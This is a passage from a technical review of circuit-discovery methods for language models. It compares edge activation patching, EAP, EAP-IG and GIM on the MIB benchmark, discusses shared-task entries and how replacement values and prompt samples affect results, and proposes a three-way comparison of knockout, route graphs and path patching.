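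More surprisingly, edge activation patching (last row) ranked the true edges worse than chance, although it measures the effect of each edge exactly. It also scored well below its own approximations on both Qwen tasks in CMD. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They gave patching fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Edin and colleagues extend the second reason, arguing that single-edge tests underestimate components when others can compensate for their loss, as in attention self-repair.

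The second explanation isn't enough on its own, because EAP also estimates each edge's effect separately. Fewer examples could explain some of the gap, but testing that fairly would require giving both methods the same prompts. For now, the result shows that measuring each edge exactly doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

### How GIM changes the gradient

GIM makes three changes to EAP's backward pass and needs no extra runs of the model. One is the flattened softmax, which corrects for attention self-repair. Another holds the layer normalisation scale fixed, so that the remaining components don't appear to make up for a missing one.

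The third corrects double counting. Suppose a head computes a query of $4x$ and a key of $5x$ from the same input, and multiplies them. With $x = 3$, the query is 12 and the key is 15, so setting $x$ to zero lowers the product from 180 to 0. The gradient is $4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$, and multiplying it by the change of 3 predicts a drop of 360. GIM halves the gradient at such products, which gives the correct drop of 180 here. Edin and colleagues admit that halving is crude, since a component may affect the query much more than the key.

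GIM had a higher CPR than EAP-IG in all 11 combinations, but its average CMD was the same. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling supporting edges from opposing ones, which improves CPR but not CMD, because CMD ignores the signs. They also object to CMD because a method that correctly detects a strong opposing component adds it to the circuit, which lowers faithfulness. The objection is reasonable for small circuits, where an opposing component can enter before the ones it normally offsets. But CPR also has a problem, because GIM's average of 2.13 means its circuits prefer the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model does. Such circuits show what supports the answer rather than how the model arrives at its actual output.

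The evidence that each change matters comes from a different task, scoring the importance of input tokens. On that task, removing any one change usually made the results worse, while adding only one to EAP helped less, and less consistently. The circuit scores therefore don't show how much of GIM's lead comes from correcting self-repair. GIM may also have been tested on different prompts from the other methods. Edin and colleagues used the benchmark's public test set, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the same EAP and EAP-IG scores as results on the private test set.

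### Later entries

Arad and colleagues report on a competition in which three teams added eight methods to the benchmark, none of them a route graph. The table shows each team's best method on indirect-object identification.

| Method | GPT-2, CMD | GPT-2, CPR | Qwen, CMD | Qwen, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three gradient methods and learned pruning | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges removed | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
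| Isolating Path Effects | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Isolating Path Effects is the entry most relevant to path patching, because it intervenes on one complete path from input to output at a time. It did very well in GPT-2 but barely better than random in Qwen. Edge activation patching showed a similar contrast between the two models in CMD. Success in GPT-2 small, where researchers developed many of these methods, may therefore not carry over to other models.

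Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, because the top method depends on the measure. They didn't compare running times. A later paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), tested RelP, which also modifies the backward pass. In Llama-3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. But the paper compares RelP only with the methods in the original benchmark, not with GIM or the competition entries.

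### How far patching can serve as a standard

Patching results also depend on the values that replace the originals. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with values from contrastive prompts and again with averages over many prompts. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2, contrastive values did much better, with a CMD of 0.03 against 0.29 for averages. The researchers expected this because the test also uses contrastive values. On the model with a known circuit, averages did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73. The large advantage of contrastive values in GPT-2 may therefore come partly from matching the method to the test.

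*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes CircuitKIT, warns that changing the replacement values can reverse the ranking of methods. Scores from separate papers are hard to compare because each research group's code sets its own replacement values. CircuitKIT therefore reports several diagnostics instead of a single faithfulness score.

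The measure of success also matters because, like the contrastive prompt, it helps define the task. Mueller and colleagues say that no measure is perfect, but they use the logit difference because Zhang and Nanda recommended it in 2024 based on experiments.

Even with these choices fixed, the estimates vary between samples of prompts. One team in the competition found that, for the same task, some edges get a positive EAP-IG score on one sample and a negative score on another. The team recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, which is a sensible precaution for any method in which the sign matters.

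The choice of inputs can also change a circuit. In the copying task described earlier, where the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" is D, Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the tokens from four bands based on their frequency in the training data. They added a mixed condition and ran ACDC three times on each of the five conditions. The circuits differed between bands, and rare tokens gave larger circuits. A researcher might conclude that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

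The functional tests suggested the opposite, because edges found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules that relied on different components. The tests did show that those circuits differed in function. The study doesn't distinguish token positions, so it can't rule out that rare and common words take different routes between tokens.

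These results make differences between route graphs and patched circuits harder to interpret. A route graph that disagrees with one ACDC circuit isn't necessarily wrong, since another ACDC run might disagree with that circuit too. It would be better to run ACDC several times, keep the edges that appear in most runs, and check whether the route graph contains them. The disagreement between runs would also show how much overlap is reasonable to expect.

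### The missing three-way comparison

We know of no study that has run attention knockout, route graphs and path patching on the same prompts. MIB doesn't include knockout, and adding it would be difficult because MIB's format requires scores for edges between components, whereas a knockout blocks edges between token positions. Existing studies compare two methods at a time. Ferrando and Voita compared route graphs with published patching circuits, and in Laya, knockout and activation patching both pointed to layer 16.

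Indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small would be a practical place to start. The last word can read from "Mary" and from each mention of "John" through 144 heads, for a total of 432 single-head edges. One forward pass would score the importance of every edge, and each edge would need one run with it blocked and one with its vector patched. The contrastive prompts would have to change all the names so that the states at all three positions differ.

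The researcher could then take each method's 20 highest-ranked edges and block each set as a group on new prompts, with matched random edges as a control. Patching each set as a group would be a useful second test, because a test that only blocks edges favours knockout, just as MIB favours methods based on contrastive prompts.
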